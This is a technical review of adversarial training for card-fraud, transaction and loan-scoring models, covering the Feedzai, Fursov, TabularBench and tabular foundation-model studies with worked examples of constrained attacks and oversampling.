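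Kireev and colleagues also used a greedy search, which changes one field at a time and picks the change with the largest effect on the score per unit of cost. On a public set of online card payments, keeping 10 or 100 partial attacks at each step instead of one changed the success rate by at most a percentage point. Their attacker could change only the card type, email domain and device on these payments, so a greedy search had few chances to miss a better attack.

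Both teams had to limit computing time. Kireev and colleagues' search needed thousands of calls to the model for a single example, so during training they replaced it with a faster method that uses gradients, which works for neural networks but not for boosted trees. Melo and colleagues kept the search but attacked only a small share of the frauds in each round. They also left changes of time out of many experiments, because including them made random search take four times as long.

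Feedzai didn't test whether the better search leads to better training. A detector trained on frauds with random edits would have been a useful comparison, since random search was a strong attack and is easy to run.

### What the experiment found

The data came from a payment processing network. Melo and colleagues included every card with at least one fraud but only 5% of the cards without any, which left about 180 million payments. They computed the derived features and then kept only the roughly 34 million payments made without the physical card, mostly online. Frauds made up 1.2% of these. They used the first ten weeks for training, the next four for validation and the last six for testing.

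Feedzai measured performance with a partial AUC, which covers only false positive rates of up to 1%, since a bank can't investigate more alerts than that. After rescaling, it equals the average share of frauds the detector catches as its false positive rate goes from 0 to 1%. The ordinary detector scored 0.42 and caught 58% of the frauds at a false positive rate of 1%. Ranking payments at random would score 0.005.

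Using validation data, the team varied the share of frauds to edit and whether to attack after a fixed number of new trees or wait until the detector had stopped improving. Editing a larger share made the detector more robust in the early rounds, but the versions ended up about equally robust, and the larger share lowered performance on unaltered data. The team therefore chose to edit 5% of the training frauds and to let the detector finish improving before each attack. With a budget of 30, this lowered the partial AUC on unaltered validation data by only 0.005, or 1%.

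On the test data, moderately strong attacks cost the ordinary detector about 30% of its performance, and the strongest ones reduced it to guessing. The adversarially trained detectors held up much better. Their resistance depended on the budget used in training:

- The detector trained with a budget of 30 was the most robust against weak attacks, and less suited to attacks that change the card.
- Detectors trained with 65 and 82 were about equally robust, partly because both budgets allow the same kinds of edit.
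- When the attacks included changes of time, training with larger budgets again protected against a wider range of attacks.

On unaltered test data, the adversarially trained detectors performed 4% to 7% worse than the ordinary one, a larger loss than the validation results had suggested. The loss was largest after training against the strongest attacks. If 0.42 is the right baseline, the average share of frauds caught falls from 42% to between 39% and 40%. If frauds were evenly spread over time, the six test weeks would contain about 120,000 of them, and the bank would miss roughly 2,000 to 3,600 more.

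The main drawback of protecting the Milan detectors was more false alarms. The Feedzai measure holds the range of false positive rates fixed, so the same kind of drawback shows up as missed frauds. An edited fraud with a new card and a small amount looks much like a customer's first purchase with a new card. A detector that learns to flag such payments has to be less strict elsewhere to keep its false positive rate below 1%.

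Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many fraudsters attack in this way. The partial AUC is an average over frauds, so the break-even point is easy to calculate. If a share q of all frauds uses moderate attacks, which reduce the ordinary detector's performance by 30%, its overall loss is 0.30q. If the trained detector loses 4% to 7% on every fraud, attacked or not, it does better overall once q exceeds 13% to 23%. For the strongest attacks, which remove nearly all of the ordinary detector's performance, the threshold is only 4% to 7%. These thresholds are optimistic, because the trained detector probably also does somewhat worse under attack than on unaltered data. The threat is also hard to assess, as Lunghi and colleagues point out, so a bank can't easily tell whether its share of attacks exceeds the thresholds.

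### How closely the attacks resemble real fraud

The attacker in these experiments knows more about the detector's output than a card thief would. Greedy search needs the fraud score of every edit it tries, but a thief sees only whether a payment goes through. Even an accepted payment tells him little, as Lunghi and colleagues note, because an investigator may look at it later and block the card. He has few cards to lose, so he can't make 500 attempts on one payment unless he has an oracle. The Feedzai budget counts the edits in the final attack but not the attempts made to find it.

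These assumptions make the test harder for the detector, which is sensible when testing a defence, but other choices make it easier. The test attacks use the same edits, prices and kind of search as the training attacks, and differ mainly in their budgets. Although they are new attacks on later payments, resisting them shows only that a detector can handle familiar kinds of edit.

Melo and colleagues hoped to build a detector that would stay reliable for longer as fraudsters changed their methods, so that a bank could retrain it less often. The real frauds in the data provide a small check on this. Some fraudsters presumably changed their methods between the validation period and the later test period. If the training had prepared the detector for those changes, its disadvantage should have shrunk on the test data, but it grew from 1% to at least 4%. This is weak evidence, since the team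 chose the detector's settings on the validation data and six weeks may be too short for fraudsters to adapt. Melo and colleagues propose a better test as future work, using data from before and after a known change in fraudsters' behaviour.

Feedzai dropped 95% of the cards without fraud from its sample, so frauds are up to 20 times as common there as in the network as a whole. At a false positive rate of 1%, about 41% of the ordinary detector's alerts in the sample would be real frauds. If the true fraud rate for these payments were 20 times lower, at 0.06%, only about 3% of the alerts would be. The comparison between the two detectors doesn't depend on the fraud rate, but a bank might have to work at a false positive rate much lower than 1%, where the detectors could rank differently.

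The dataset is proprietary, so outsiders can't check these results on the same payments. The prices are specific to this project, and Melo and colleagues call them illustrative. Six of the seven authors worked at Feedzai when they did the research, and the company sells fraud detection to banks, so it has an interest in showing that its methods can withstand attack. Melo and colleagues did report how much performance dropped on unaltered data, including the less flattering test figures. The paper appeared at a 2023 workshop on machine learning in finance, and independent work that could confirm or correct it is scarce. In a doctoral thesis two years later, Lunghi counted only a handful of attempts to apply adversarial techniques to card fraud.

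## Adding crafted records instead of replacing real ones

The Milan and Feedzai procedures both replace one real record in the training data with each crafted one. Other researchers keep the real records and add the crafted ones, as Goodfellow and colleagues did when they trained on each image together with its altered version. Adding crafted frauds raises the share of frauds in the training data, and that alone can make a detector flag more payments.

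### What each choice does to the share of frauds

Suppose a bank has 10,000 training records, including 100 frauds, and crafts 50 more frauds by editing 50 of the records.

| Training data | Legitimate | Real frauds | Crafted frauds | Share of frauds | Legitimate records per fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 9,900 | 100 | 0 | 1.00% | 99 |
| Crafted frauds replace legitimate records | 9,850 | 100 | 50 | 1.50% | 65.7 |
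| Crafted frauds replace real frauds | 9,900 | 50 | 50 | 1.00% | 99 |
| Crafted frauds added, originals legitimate | 9,900 | 100 | 50 | 1.49% | 66 |
| Crafted frauds added, originals frauds | 9,900 | 100 | 50 | 1.49% | 66 |

If the originals were legitimate, as in Milan, adding and replacing give almost the same balance of fraudulent and legitimate records. The choice then depends on other factors. For example, keeping both versions would put the same payment in the customer's history twice. If the originals were frauds, as at Feedzai, replacing half of them leaves the balance unchanged but removes half of the real frauds from the training data. Feedzai kept this loss small by editing only 5% of its training frauds.

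Adding the crafted records increases the number of frauds in the training data by half. If the crafted frauds were exactly like the real ones, a well-calibrated detector would multiply the odds of fraud by 1.5 for every payment, and a payment that used to score 0.10 would score about 0.14. A bank that flags everything above 0.12 would now flag that payment, even though the detector had learned nothing new from the crafted frauds. In practice, scores should rise most for payments that resemble the crafted frauds.

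The bank can cancel the overall shift by giving each fraud a weight of two-thirds during training, or by raising its threshold. As with the Milan surrogates, a fair test of the added records would compare detectors at the same false positive rate.

### Adding altered purchase sequences

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (Fursov, Morozov and colleagues, 2021) is an early study of this approach. Its neural networks perform tasks other than fraud detection. On two datasets they predict which of four age groups a client belongs to, on a third whether the client will leave the bank, and on a fourth whether a borrower will default.

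The networks process a client's purchases in order. Each purchase has an amount, a time and a merchant category code, which gives the type of business, such as a pharmacy. Fursov and colleagues call these codes tokens because the networks process them much as a language model processes words.

This design avoids the main objection to adding records. The network takes the purchases themselves as input, so nobody has to recalculate derived features. Each training example is a client's whole sequence of purchases, so the developer can put an altered copy beside the original without adding a payment to anyone's history.

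An attacker can replace a token or append a transaction. If a client has paid at a supermarket, a pharmacy and a petrol station, a replacement attack might change the pharmacy to a bookshop. The client can't do this because the bank has already recorded the payment. An appending attack keeps all three purchases and adds a fourth, so the client only has to buy something at the bookshop. That purchase doesn't have to be expensive. In a test on a model that predicts age, appending one purchase left 9% of predictions intact when the amount was capped at 300, and 4% when it was capped at 100,000.

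The attacker chooses the new codes with an oracle. Fursov and colleagues trained the target network on 65% of the data and the oracle on the other 35%. They used two main ways of choosing:

- **FGSM.** The network represents each merchant code as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The attack takes gradient-sign steps on that list, then picks the real code whose embedding is closest. The result is always a code that exists, unlike the card in the earlier example that was 90% Visa and 10% Mastercard.
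- **Sampling Fool.** The attack hides some of the codes and asks a language model trained on purchase sequences to fill them in. It generates 100 or more plausible versions and keeps the one that fools the oracle best.

Each also has a version that appends records, marked "Concat". The table gives results for the second age dataset, where the target network's ordinary accuracy was 66.3%. The last column comes from a separate network that classifies sequences as attacked or real, where guessing would give 50%.

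| Attack | Method | Average number of changes | Adversarial accuracy | Accuracy of the separate network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling Fool | replaces | 5.2 | 29% | 62.3% |
| Concat Sampling Fool | appends | 2 | 25% | 98.6% |
| FGSM | replaces | 3.5 | 21% | 94.6% |
| Concat FGSM | appends | 4 | 19% | 99.5% |

Two extra purchases were therefore enough to do about as much damage as rewriting five old ones.

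### How many examples the training needed

To defend the network, Fursov and colleagues added attacked sequences with their correct labels to the training data and fine-tuned the network on the larger set. They then plotted adversarial accuracy against the number of added examples, averaged over ten runs. The published curve covers only the second age dataset, though they report similar results for the others. Robustness rose quickly, and about 15,000 examples were enough to protect the network against most of the attacks. Sampling Fool became less effective but still worked.

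It is hard to tell how large an addition 15,000 examples is. The paper lists 6,886 clients for this dataset. If each client has one sequence, the 65% used for training would be about 4,500 sequences, and the added ones would outnumber them by more than three to one. But the paper also lists 3.95 million transactions and an average of 42.5 per sequence, which implies about 93,000 sequences. The additions would then equal about a quarter of the real training data.

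The measure of robustness is also ambiguous. Fursov and colleagues describe adversarial accuracy as the share of attacked sequences that the network classifies correctly, but their formula counts the predictions that an attack leaves unchanged, right or wrong. The difference matters because they compare the adversarial accuracy curve with the network's ordinary accuracy of 66%. If they used the formula, an adversarial accuracy of 66% would mean that attacks still changed about a third of the network's predictions.

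The gradient attacks were probably easier to learn because they kept using the same few suspicious merchant codes, which a network can learn to ignore. On the first age dataset, Concat FGSM used only 8% of the available codes, and 11% of its insertions were codes the client had used before. Sampling Fool used 62% of the codes, and 80% of its insertions were already in the client's history. A network can't ignore such ordinary purchases without losing information about real clients.

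Sampling Fool rewrites purchases that the bank has already recorded, which makes its success less alarming. A client could carry out the version that appends records, but the separate network recognised this version almost every time. However, the recognition test used equal numbers of real and attacked sequences. If only one sequence in a thousand were an attack and the network wrongly flagged 1.4% of real sequences, it would raise about 14 false alarms for every attack it could catch.

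Fursov and colleagues don't report the network's accuracy on unaltered sequences after fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether the added examples reduced it. A later study with one of the same authors suggests that they may have. In *Designing an attack-defense game*, Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues (2023) ran a competition in which some teams attacked models that predict credit default and others defended them. The researchers tried several established kinds of adversarial training and indicate that these lowered performance on clean data, but give no figures.

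The best attack in the competition was a variation on Sampling Fool. Attackers could change up to ten of a client's transactions. When they had access to the basic neural network, the attack reduced its AUROC from 0.704 to 0.396, which is worse than guessing. When they had access only to a boosted-tree model, the attack reduced the network's AUROC only to 0.692. Access to a similar model mattered much more here than in *Foe for Fraud*, where nearly all the successful attacks on a logistic regression also fooled a random forest.

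The winning defence removed records instead of adding them. A filter, trained on examples of attacks, deleted transactions that looked altered, and an ensemble of boosted trees scored the rest. Its AUROC was 0.753 without an attack and never fell below 0.715 in the tests. Zaytsev and colleagues' claim of no loss on clean data holds for only one of their two test sets. On the other, the filtered ensemble scored 0.720 and a single boosted model without the filter scored 0.728. The filter had also trained on some of the attacks used in the tests, so it may do worse against unfamiliar ones.

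### Ordinary oversampling

Developers were adding artificial frauds to training data long before anyone worried about adversarial examples, simply because real frauds are scarce. The standard method comes from Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*. It picks a record x from the rare class, picks one of that record's nearest neighbours z in the same class, and places a new record at a random point on the line between them:

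x_new = x + λ(z − x), with λ drawn evenly from 0 to 1

The toy detector from the start of the report, with weights of 2 and −1, shows how SMOTE differs from adversarial training. The detector catches frauds at (0.3, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.3), with logits of 0.5 and 1.5. With λ = 0.5, SMOTE places a new fraud halfway between them, at (0.6, 0.2). The logit there is 1.0 and the score is 0.73, so the detector already catches the new fraud. The gradient-sign attack instead moved the first fraud to (0.1, 0.3), where the score was 0.48 and the detector missed it.

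The gap between label and score is 0.27 for the SMOTE record and 0.52 for the adversarial one, so training on the adversarial record corrects the detector more. For any linear detector, the logit at a point between two frauds lies between theirs. If the detector catches both frauds, it therefore also catches any record SMOTE creates between them.

SMOTE runs once, before training, so it can't target the detector's mistakes. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) notes that SMOTE also gives every rare record the same chance of being a starting point. The 2002 paper suggested focusing on misclassified records as future work, and some later variants do this. SMOTEBoost, for example, generates new records in each round of boosting. These variants come closer to adversarial training, but they still interpolate between known examples rather than search for an edit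 that a fraudster could make.

Like gradient steps, interpolation can produce impossible payments. Suppose one card has made two payments totalling €100, an average of €50, and another has made four totalling €400, an average of €100. The midpoint has three payments, a total of €250 and an average of €75, but the average should be about €83.

Developers often use SMOTE to make the two classes equal in size. With 9,900 legitimate records and 100 frauds, this takes 9,800 synthetic frauds, compared with 50 in the earlier example. Adding them multiplies the odds of fraud in the training data by 99, so a payment with a true risk of 1% gets a score of about 50%. A bank can still rank payments by these scores, but it can't use them directly to estimate losses.

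Intharah and colleagues tested SMOTE with six learning algorithms on 110 two-class datasets from many fields. It made the predicted probabilities less accurate in 470 of 636 comparisons, and improved PR-AUC over no resampling in only 34%. It helped the models catch more of the rare class at their default threshold, but lowering the threshold has a similar effect without changing the probabilities. Intharah and colleagues conclude that anyone proposing a new way to generate rare records should use a strong learning algorithm to compare it with two simpler remedies, tuning the threshold and giving the rare class more weight.

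### Generating frauds that are hard to classify

Tian, Xiao and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training–Based Deep Imbalanced Learning*, try to correct the shortage of frauds and the detector's vulnerability to attack at the same time. Their method, ATDIL, uses an adversarial autoencoder to generate artificial records of the rare class that are also meant to be difficult for the detector.

An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses a record into a few numbers called its code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the record from that code. An adversarial autoencoder adds a third network, which tries to tell these codes from random numbers drawn from a simple distribution, such as a bell curve. The encoder learns to produce codes that the third network can't tell from the random numbers. After training, a developer can give the decoder new random numbers from the same distribution to create a record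 that resembles the training data.

The word "adversarial" in the name refers to this contest between networks, not to fooling a fraud detector. A standard adversarial autoencoder trained on frauds would do roughly the same job as SMOTE, although it could learn more complicated patterns than straight lines between neighbours. ATDIL also requires the new records to be adversarial to the detector. Like the training of Mądry and colleagues, it has an optimisation problem nested inside the training of the model. Tian and colleagues derive the form of the best solution to this inner problem and prove that their procedure converges under mild assumptions. Convergence means that the training settles down, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector will resist a real fraudster.

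The two aims of such a generator conflict. The easiest way to make a "fraud" that the detector misses is to generate an ordinary legitimate payment and label it as fraud. Training on many of these would increase false alarms. The generator therefore has to stay close to real frauds, but if it stays too close, the detector will already catch its records. The label on a Feedzai fraud is credible because the record began as a real fraud, which isn't true of a generated record. A decoder also doesn't automatically keep the derived features consistent.

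However, a trained generator can produce a record in a single pass, whereas Melo and colleagues had to search for edits to each fraud separately. Tian and colleagues emphasise that their method needs little computation.

The researchers tested ATDIL on seven real financial datasets and report that it outperformed leading methods for imbalanced data on several measures and was more resilient under attack. The paper's abstract gives no figures and doesn't name the datasets or competing methods, so it doesn't show whether ATDIL beats a tuned threshold or heavier weights on frauds, which attacks it resists, or how many extra false alarms it causes. The code is public, so other researchers can examine these points. A later section covers benchmark studies that include generated training data.

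In *Rethinking Cost-Sensitive Classification in Deep Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Chen, Al Kontar and colleagues (2025) used the same principle to target a model's most serious errors. They generated examples that made those errors as likely as possible, then trained the model on them. On image collections, including photographs of medicines, this reduced serious errors while overall accuracy stayed about the same. A bank could target large missed frauds in the same way.

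*ProFraudGuard*, a paper from Amazon, replaces the autoencoder with a large language model. The language model generates simulated fraud, a detector trains against it, and the two keep adapting to each other. *ProFraudGuard* reports that the system found 21.5% more of the fraud cases that had evaded earlier detection, and that 91% of the cases in the riskiest tenth of its scores were frauds. At least 9.1% of all the cases must therefore have been frauds, about 600 times the European rate for card payments. This makes the precision figure a poor guide to how many false alarms the system would raise on ordinary payments.

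## Adversarial training in benchmarks of tabular neural networks and foundation models

The studies so far used different data, attacks and measures, so their results are hard to compare. A benchmark avoids this by running one attack on many models. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) does this for more than 200 neural networks, trained with and without adversarial examples, and with and without generated records like those in the previous section. The financial part of the benchmark uses loans instead of payments, but it has enough published figures to check whether a more robust model simply flags more people, which most of the fraud studies leave open.

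### Attacks that keep a record valid

The benchmark needs an attack that produces only records a lender could receive. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of domain constraint: which fields an attacker can change, the range of each field, its type (such as a whole number or a category), and relations between fields. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 attack papers, gives an example of a relation in which an applicant's total debt equals mortgage debt plus credit card debt.

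Suppose an applicant owes €150,000 on a mortgage and €10,000 on credit cards. The lender has the mortgage on file, so the applicant can't change that field. A hypothetical model computes the logit 0.04T + 0.10C − 7, where T is total debt and C is card debt, both in thousands of euros, and rejects any application that scores above 0.5.

| Stage | Mortgage | Card debt | Total debt | Score | Valid |
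|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | €150,000 | €10,000 | €160,000 | 0.60 | yes |
| First gradient step | €150,000 | €8,000 | €150,000 | 0.45 | no |
| First repair | €150,000 | €8,000 | €158,000 | 0.53 | yes |
| Second gradient step | €150,000 | €6,000 | €148,000 | 0.38 | no |
| Second repair | €150,000 | €6,000 | €156,000 | 0.46 | yes |

The first gradient step gets the application accepted, but only because the total is €8,000 too low. Once the attack recalculates the total, the model rejects the application again. After a second step and repair, the application is both valid and accepted.

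CAPGD, short for Constrained Adaptive PGD, works in this way. It looks for a record that maximises

(the model's loss) − (the sum of the penalties)

Each penalty is zero if the record obeys the rule and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. For the debt rule, the penalty could be the €8,000 gap. After every gradient step, CAPGD brings the record back within the perturbation budget and recalculates any field that the others determine. It halves its step size when progress stalls. It runs once from the original record and once from a random point nearby.

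These changes made CAPGD much more effective than CPGD, an earlier version that also used penalties but shrank its steps on a fixed schedule. On the loan data, CPGD didn't fool any of the five networks tested, while CAPGD cut the share of risky loans they flagged from 66–70% to 0.2–56%.

The repair works only for rules that define one field as a formula of the others. CAPGD handles all other rules through the penalties alone. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general repair, in which a diffusion model moves an attacked record step by step towards values that satisfy non-linear rules.

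MOEVA searches by evolution instead of following a gradient, so it also works on tree models. It creates many altered copies of a record, combines and mutates them, and keeps the best for the next generation. It compares the copies on three goals: a low probability of the correct class, a small distance from the original, and small penalties. In the debt example, the invalid record with a score of 0.45 and the valid one with a score of 0.53 could both survive the first round, because each does better on one goal. Their descendants might do well on both goals. The benchmark runs MOEVA for 100 generations with 100 new copies each, or about 10,000 attempts per record.

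The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first and uses MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD fails. This saves time because CAPGD is about 75 times faster, but MOEVA is still necessary. On a botnet traffic dataset whose records must obey 360 rules, CAPGD didn't fool any network, while CAA reduced one network's detection rate from 96% to zero.

A valid record can still have the wrong label, because the benchmark keeps the original label even when the change could alter a person's actual risk. If the applicant really pays off €4,000 of card debt, he may be a safer borrower, and a model that now accepts him may be right. Dyrmishi and colleagues make the same point about employment. The problem matters less for card fraud, because a payment with a stolen card is still fraud when the amount is smaller.

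### How constraints change the measured result

The benchmark attacks only records that somebody would want to disguise. In the loan data, these are loans that the borrower failed to repay. Robust accuracy is the share of these loans that the model still flags under attack, and clean accuracy is the share it flags without an attack. An attack that produces an invalid record counts as failed.

This rule can make a weak model look safe if the attack ignores the constraints. The TabTransformer network flagged 69.5% of risky loans without an attack and the same share under an attack that ignored the relations between fields, but only 7.9% under CAA. The other four networks also seemed completely robust to the unconstrained attack. Zeng and colleagues found the same pattern in their own loan experiment.

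Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, handle unrealistic records differently. Their open-source tool, AURORA, gives a successful attack less weight if the altered record is far from the original. It calculates a threshold distance T from the dataset. If the altered record exceeds T by an amount x, its weight is

- 1 − 0.9x/T, for x up to T
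- T / (20(x − T/2)), for larger x

With a threshold of 10, an attack at distance 8 counts in full, one at distance 15 counts as 0.55, and one at distance 30 counts as about 0.03.

AURORA also adds distance for each invalid category, but according to Silva and colleagues' description, it does so only if the record is already beyond the threshold. A card that is 90% Visa and 10% Mastercard could therefore count in full if the rest of the record has barely changed. The validity check covers categories but not sums, so it would also miss the wrong total in the debt example.

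Reducing the weight of unrealistic attacks can only make a model look more robust. The loan results show that constraints can also make it look less robust, because an attack that follows the rules from the start finds valid records that a careless attack misses. AURORA includes constrained versions of its attacks, but they round numbers and restore categories after altering a record, much like the Sony team's repairs. Silva and colleagues demonstrate the tool on network intrusion, so its effect on financial data is still unknown.

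### Adversarial training on the loan data

TabularBench's five tasks are scoring loans, predicting the survival of intensive-care patients, and detecting botnets, malware and phishing addresses. Its loan data come from Lending Club and cover 1.22 million loans, 20% of which were never repaid. The attack can't change the fields that the lender controls.

The perturbation budget is a distance of 0.5. If the developer rescales every number to run from 0 to 1, as in the benchmark's sample code, an attacker can move one field by half its range, or four fields by a quarter each. Unlike a cost-based budget, this one does not depend on how difficult each edit is.

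Simonetto and colleagues trained five types of neural network. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, the mechanism behind language models. RLN learns how strongly to restrain each weight, STG learns which features to ignore, and VIME is first trained to fill in hidden values. Their AUROC on unaltered loan records ranged from 0.709 to 0.722, close to XGBoost's 0.723.

The table gives the results without generated records. The published precision and recall let readers calculate the share of good loans that each network flags.

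| Network | Training | Good loans flagged | Risky loans flagged, clean | Risky loans flagged, under CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | ordinary | 38% | 69.5% | 7.9% |
| TabTransformer | adversarial | 45% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | ordinary | 37% | 68.3% | 0.0% |
| RLN | adversarial | 39% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | ordinary | 36% | 67.0% | 2.4% |
| VIME | adversarial | 35% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
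| STG | ordinary | 36% | 66.4% | 53.6% |
| STG | adversarial | 6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | ordinary | 35% | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| TabNet | adversarial | 0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

After ordinary training, the five networks differed little in the shares of good and risky loans they flagged. Under attack, STG still flagged more than half of the risky loans, while RLN flagged none. It may help that STG ignores some features, because an attacker gains nothing by changing them.

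RLN gives the best evidence for adversarial training. The training raised its detection rate under attack from zero to 63%, while the share of good loans it flagged rose by only about two percentage points. Flagging more loans overall can't explain an improvement of that size. Its AUROC barely changed, from 0.719 to 0.716. TabTransformer's detection rate improved about as much, but it also flagged noticeably more good loans.

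The same training made STG and TabNet almost useless at their normal thresholds. Both could still rank loans to some extent, with AUROCs of 0.679 and 0.656, so a lender could recover part of the lost performance by lowering the score at which it rejects an application. The failures may also depend on a single training run. Simonetto and colleagues average their results over five seeds, but the clean results are identical across all five, which suggests they repeated only the attack, not the training.

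Even the successful networks flag more than a third of good loans. A bank that screens payments can tolerate a false positive rate of perhaps 1%, and these results don't measure how much protection would remain at that rate.

### What generated records added

The benchmark combines adversarial training with six ways of creating extra records. Five are generative models that learn the distribution of the training data. They include TVAE, a type of autoencoder, and CTGAN, which trains a generator against a second network that learns to recognise its output. The sixth, Cutmix, takes two real records of the same class and swaps half of their fields. It resembles SMOTE but swaps values instead of averaging them. Unless repaired, a new record could combine one applicant's total debt with another applicant's mortgage.

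During training, each batch of real records comes with an equal number of generated ones. The training attack then alters half of the real records and half of the generated ones. These are the results for four of the networks after adversarial training. The first figure in each cell is the share of risky loans flagged without an attack, and the second is the share flagged under CAA:

| Generated records | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG |
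|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% / 70.3% | 69.5% / 63.0% | 65.5% / 10.4% | 15.6% / 12.1% |
| CTGAN | 79.5% / 78.5% | 73.7% / 54.3% | 78.9% / 76.8% | 82.0% / 81.2% |
| TVAE | 68.7% / 66.5% | 67.0% / 64.3% | 67.8% / 66.1% | 68.9% / 67.8% |
| GOGGLE | 63.6% / 60.5% | 67.8% / 32.0% | 56.8% / 53.2% | 69.4% / 68.2% |
| Cutmix | 72.5% / 71.0% | 58.1% / 47.0% | 57.0% / 52.9% | 37.6% / 36.2% |

CTGAN has the highest figures in the table, but the networks trained with it flagged 46% to 58% of good loans. With TVAE, all four networks flagged 38% to 40% of good loans, only slightly more than after ordinary training, and still caught at least 64% of risky loans under attack. TVAE is therefore probably the better choice for this task.

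VIME and STG benefited most. Adversarial training alone raised VIME's robust accuracy to only 10%, but adding TVAE records raised it to 66%, while the share of good loans it flagged rose from 35% to 39%. Generated records didn't help VIME without adversarial training. With CTGAN records and ordinary training, it flagged 77% of risky loans on clean data but only 2% under attack.

With CTGAN records, STG flagged about 58% of good loans after both ordinary and adversarial training. At these nearly equal false positive rates, its robust accuracy was 59.5% after ordinary training and 81.2% after adversarial training.

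Generated records can improve a network's clean accuracy but harm its robustness, as happened with RLN. Adding CTGAN records to RLN's adversarial training raised the share of risky loans it flagged on clean data from 69.5% to 73.7%, but lowered the share under attack from 63.0% to 54.3%. RLN also flagged more good loans, so it lost robustness even though it had become more likely to flag loans in general.

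On the loans, CTGAN was the best method for clean performance only when measured by the share of risky borrowers caught, although Simonetto and colleagues call it the best on every task. With ordinary training, CTGAN lowered the AUROC of all five networks, so they became worse at telling risky loans from good ones.

A similar problem affects the reported link between clean and robust accuracy. On the loans, the correlation between the two rose from 0.15 after ordinary training to 0.76 after adversarial training. But a network scores 100% on both measures if it flags everything and zero on both if it flags nothing. Different versions of TabNet did each. With GOGGLE records and adversarial training, its robust accuracy was perfect because it flagged every loan.

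No method of generating records was best for every combination of task and network. Cutmix, the simplest, gave the most robust network in 7 of the 20 combinations, and adversarial training without generated records did so in 4. A bank would have to test these methods on its own data and measure false positives as well as robust accuracy.

### Models that read labelled rows

The developer of a tabular foundation model trains it once, on a very large number of artificial tables. A user then gives it some labelled rows, called the context, together with the rows to classify. The model predicts the missing labels from the context without changing its weights, so it doesn't need to train on the bank's data.

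*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) attacked two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with the same loan data and the same budget of 0.5. In these experiments, neither model could use more than 10,000 rows of context. At the European rate of card fraud, 10,000 randomly chosen payments would contain only one or two frauds, so a bank using these models for fraud detection would have to include far more frauds in the context than occur naturally.

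CAA reduced the share of risky loans that TabPFNv2 flagged from 59.7% to 9.0%, and TabICL's share from 59.6% to 10.2%. XGBoost did little better, with its share falling from 67.9% to 10.3%.

An attacker's success depended partly on knowing the target model's context. Djilani and colleagues crafted altered records on one copy of TabPFNv2 and submitted them to another, the target. The target flagged 9% of risky loans when both copies had the same context, 33% when the attacker had collected a different sample of loans from the same lender, and 46% when the attacker had only a tenth of the target's context. A bank that uses such a model should therefore keep its context rows secret, but secrecy isn't enough. TabPFNv2 flagged 10% of risky loans when the attacks were made on a VIME network trained on the lender's full training data.

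### Replacing rows in the context

Djilani and colleagues adapted adversarial training to these models in two ways. The first, adversarial fine-tuning, changes the model's weights as usual. The second leaves the weights alone and replaces rows of the context with adversarial versions. They call it adversarial in-context learning:

1. Divide the context into five parts.
2. Take out one part and use the other four as the context.
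3. Attack selected rows in the part taken out, always starting from their original values.
4. Put the altered rows back in place of the originals, with the same labels.
5. Repeat this for the other parts, then divide the rows again and start another round, for up to 20 rounds.

From the second part onwards, the attack runs against a context that already contains altered rows, so it produces examples adapted to the defence as it develops. The attack always starts from the original values, so the changes do not add up over the rounds.

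Like the Milan and Feedzai methods, this method replaces records instead of adding them, and like Feedzai's it keeps their labels. Replacement is convenient here because the context size is limited, so every added row would take the place of another row anyway, though Djilani and colleagues don't present this as the reason.

The table gives the share of risky loans flagged. The defence used a smaller budget, 0.3, than the test attacks.

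| Defence | TabPFNv2, clean | TabPFNv2, CAPGD | TabPFNv2, CAA | TabICL, clean | TabICL, CAPGD | TabICL, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 22.4% | 9.0% | 59.6% | 18.5% | 10.2% |
| Context altered with CAPGD | 55.8% | 42.0% | 14.7% | 58.8% | 47.1% | 20.8% |
| Context altered with CAA | 60.4% | 49.3% | 41.2% | 60.3% | 51.2% | 39.6% |
| Weights fine-tuned with CAA | 62.7% | 20.6% | 12.0% | 54.4% | 22.6% | 20.4% |

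Altering the context with CAA raised the robust accuracy of both models to about 40%, with almost no loss of performance on clean data. TabPFNv2 flagged about 30% of good loans both before and after the change, and its AUROC fell from 0.712 to 0.710. The defence also worked on the other two tasks. For example, it raised TabPFNv2's robust accuracy on phishing addresses from 25% to 69%.

The attack used in the defence mattered a great deal. A context altered with CAPGD gave TabPFNv2 good protection against CAPGD but little against CAA. Mądry and colleagues had found a similar weakness in image networks trained on single-step attacks and then tested against PGD.

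Fine-tuning helped much less. Djilani and colleagues suggest that this is because these models depend more on the context than on their weights for a new task. The learning rate, one millionth, may also have been too low to change the weights enough to help. Djilani and colleagues state that the in-context defence beat fine-tuning in every case, but on phishing addresses, TabPFNv2 scored 26% under CAA with a context altered by CAPGD and 32% after fine-tuning with CAPGD.

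The defended foundation models were still less robust on the loans than the best conventional networks. In the same comparison, an adversarially trained TabTransformer flagged 70% of risky loans under CAA, and RLN flagged 63%. But the foundation models were more consistent, since neither collapsed as STG and TabNet did.

### How hard the tests were

Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that researchers should test attacks on defended models and adapt those attacks to the defence. The benchmark tests defended models but does not adapt its attacks, which Simonetto and colleagues list as a limitation. They explain that they studied only adversarial training because other defences have failed once attackers knew about them.

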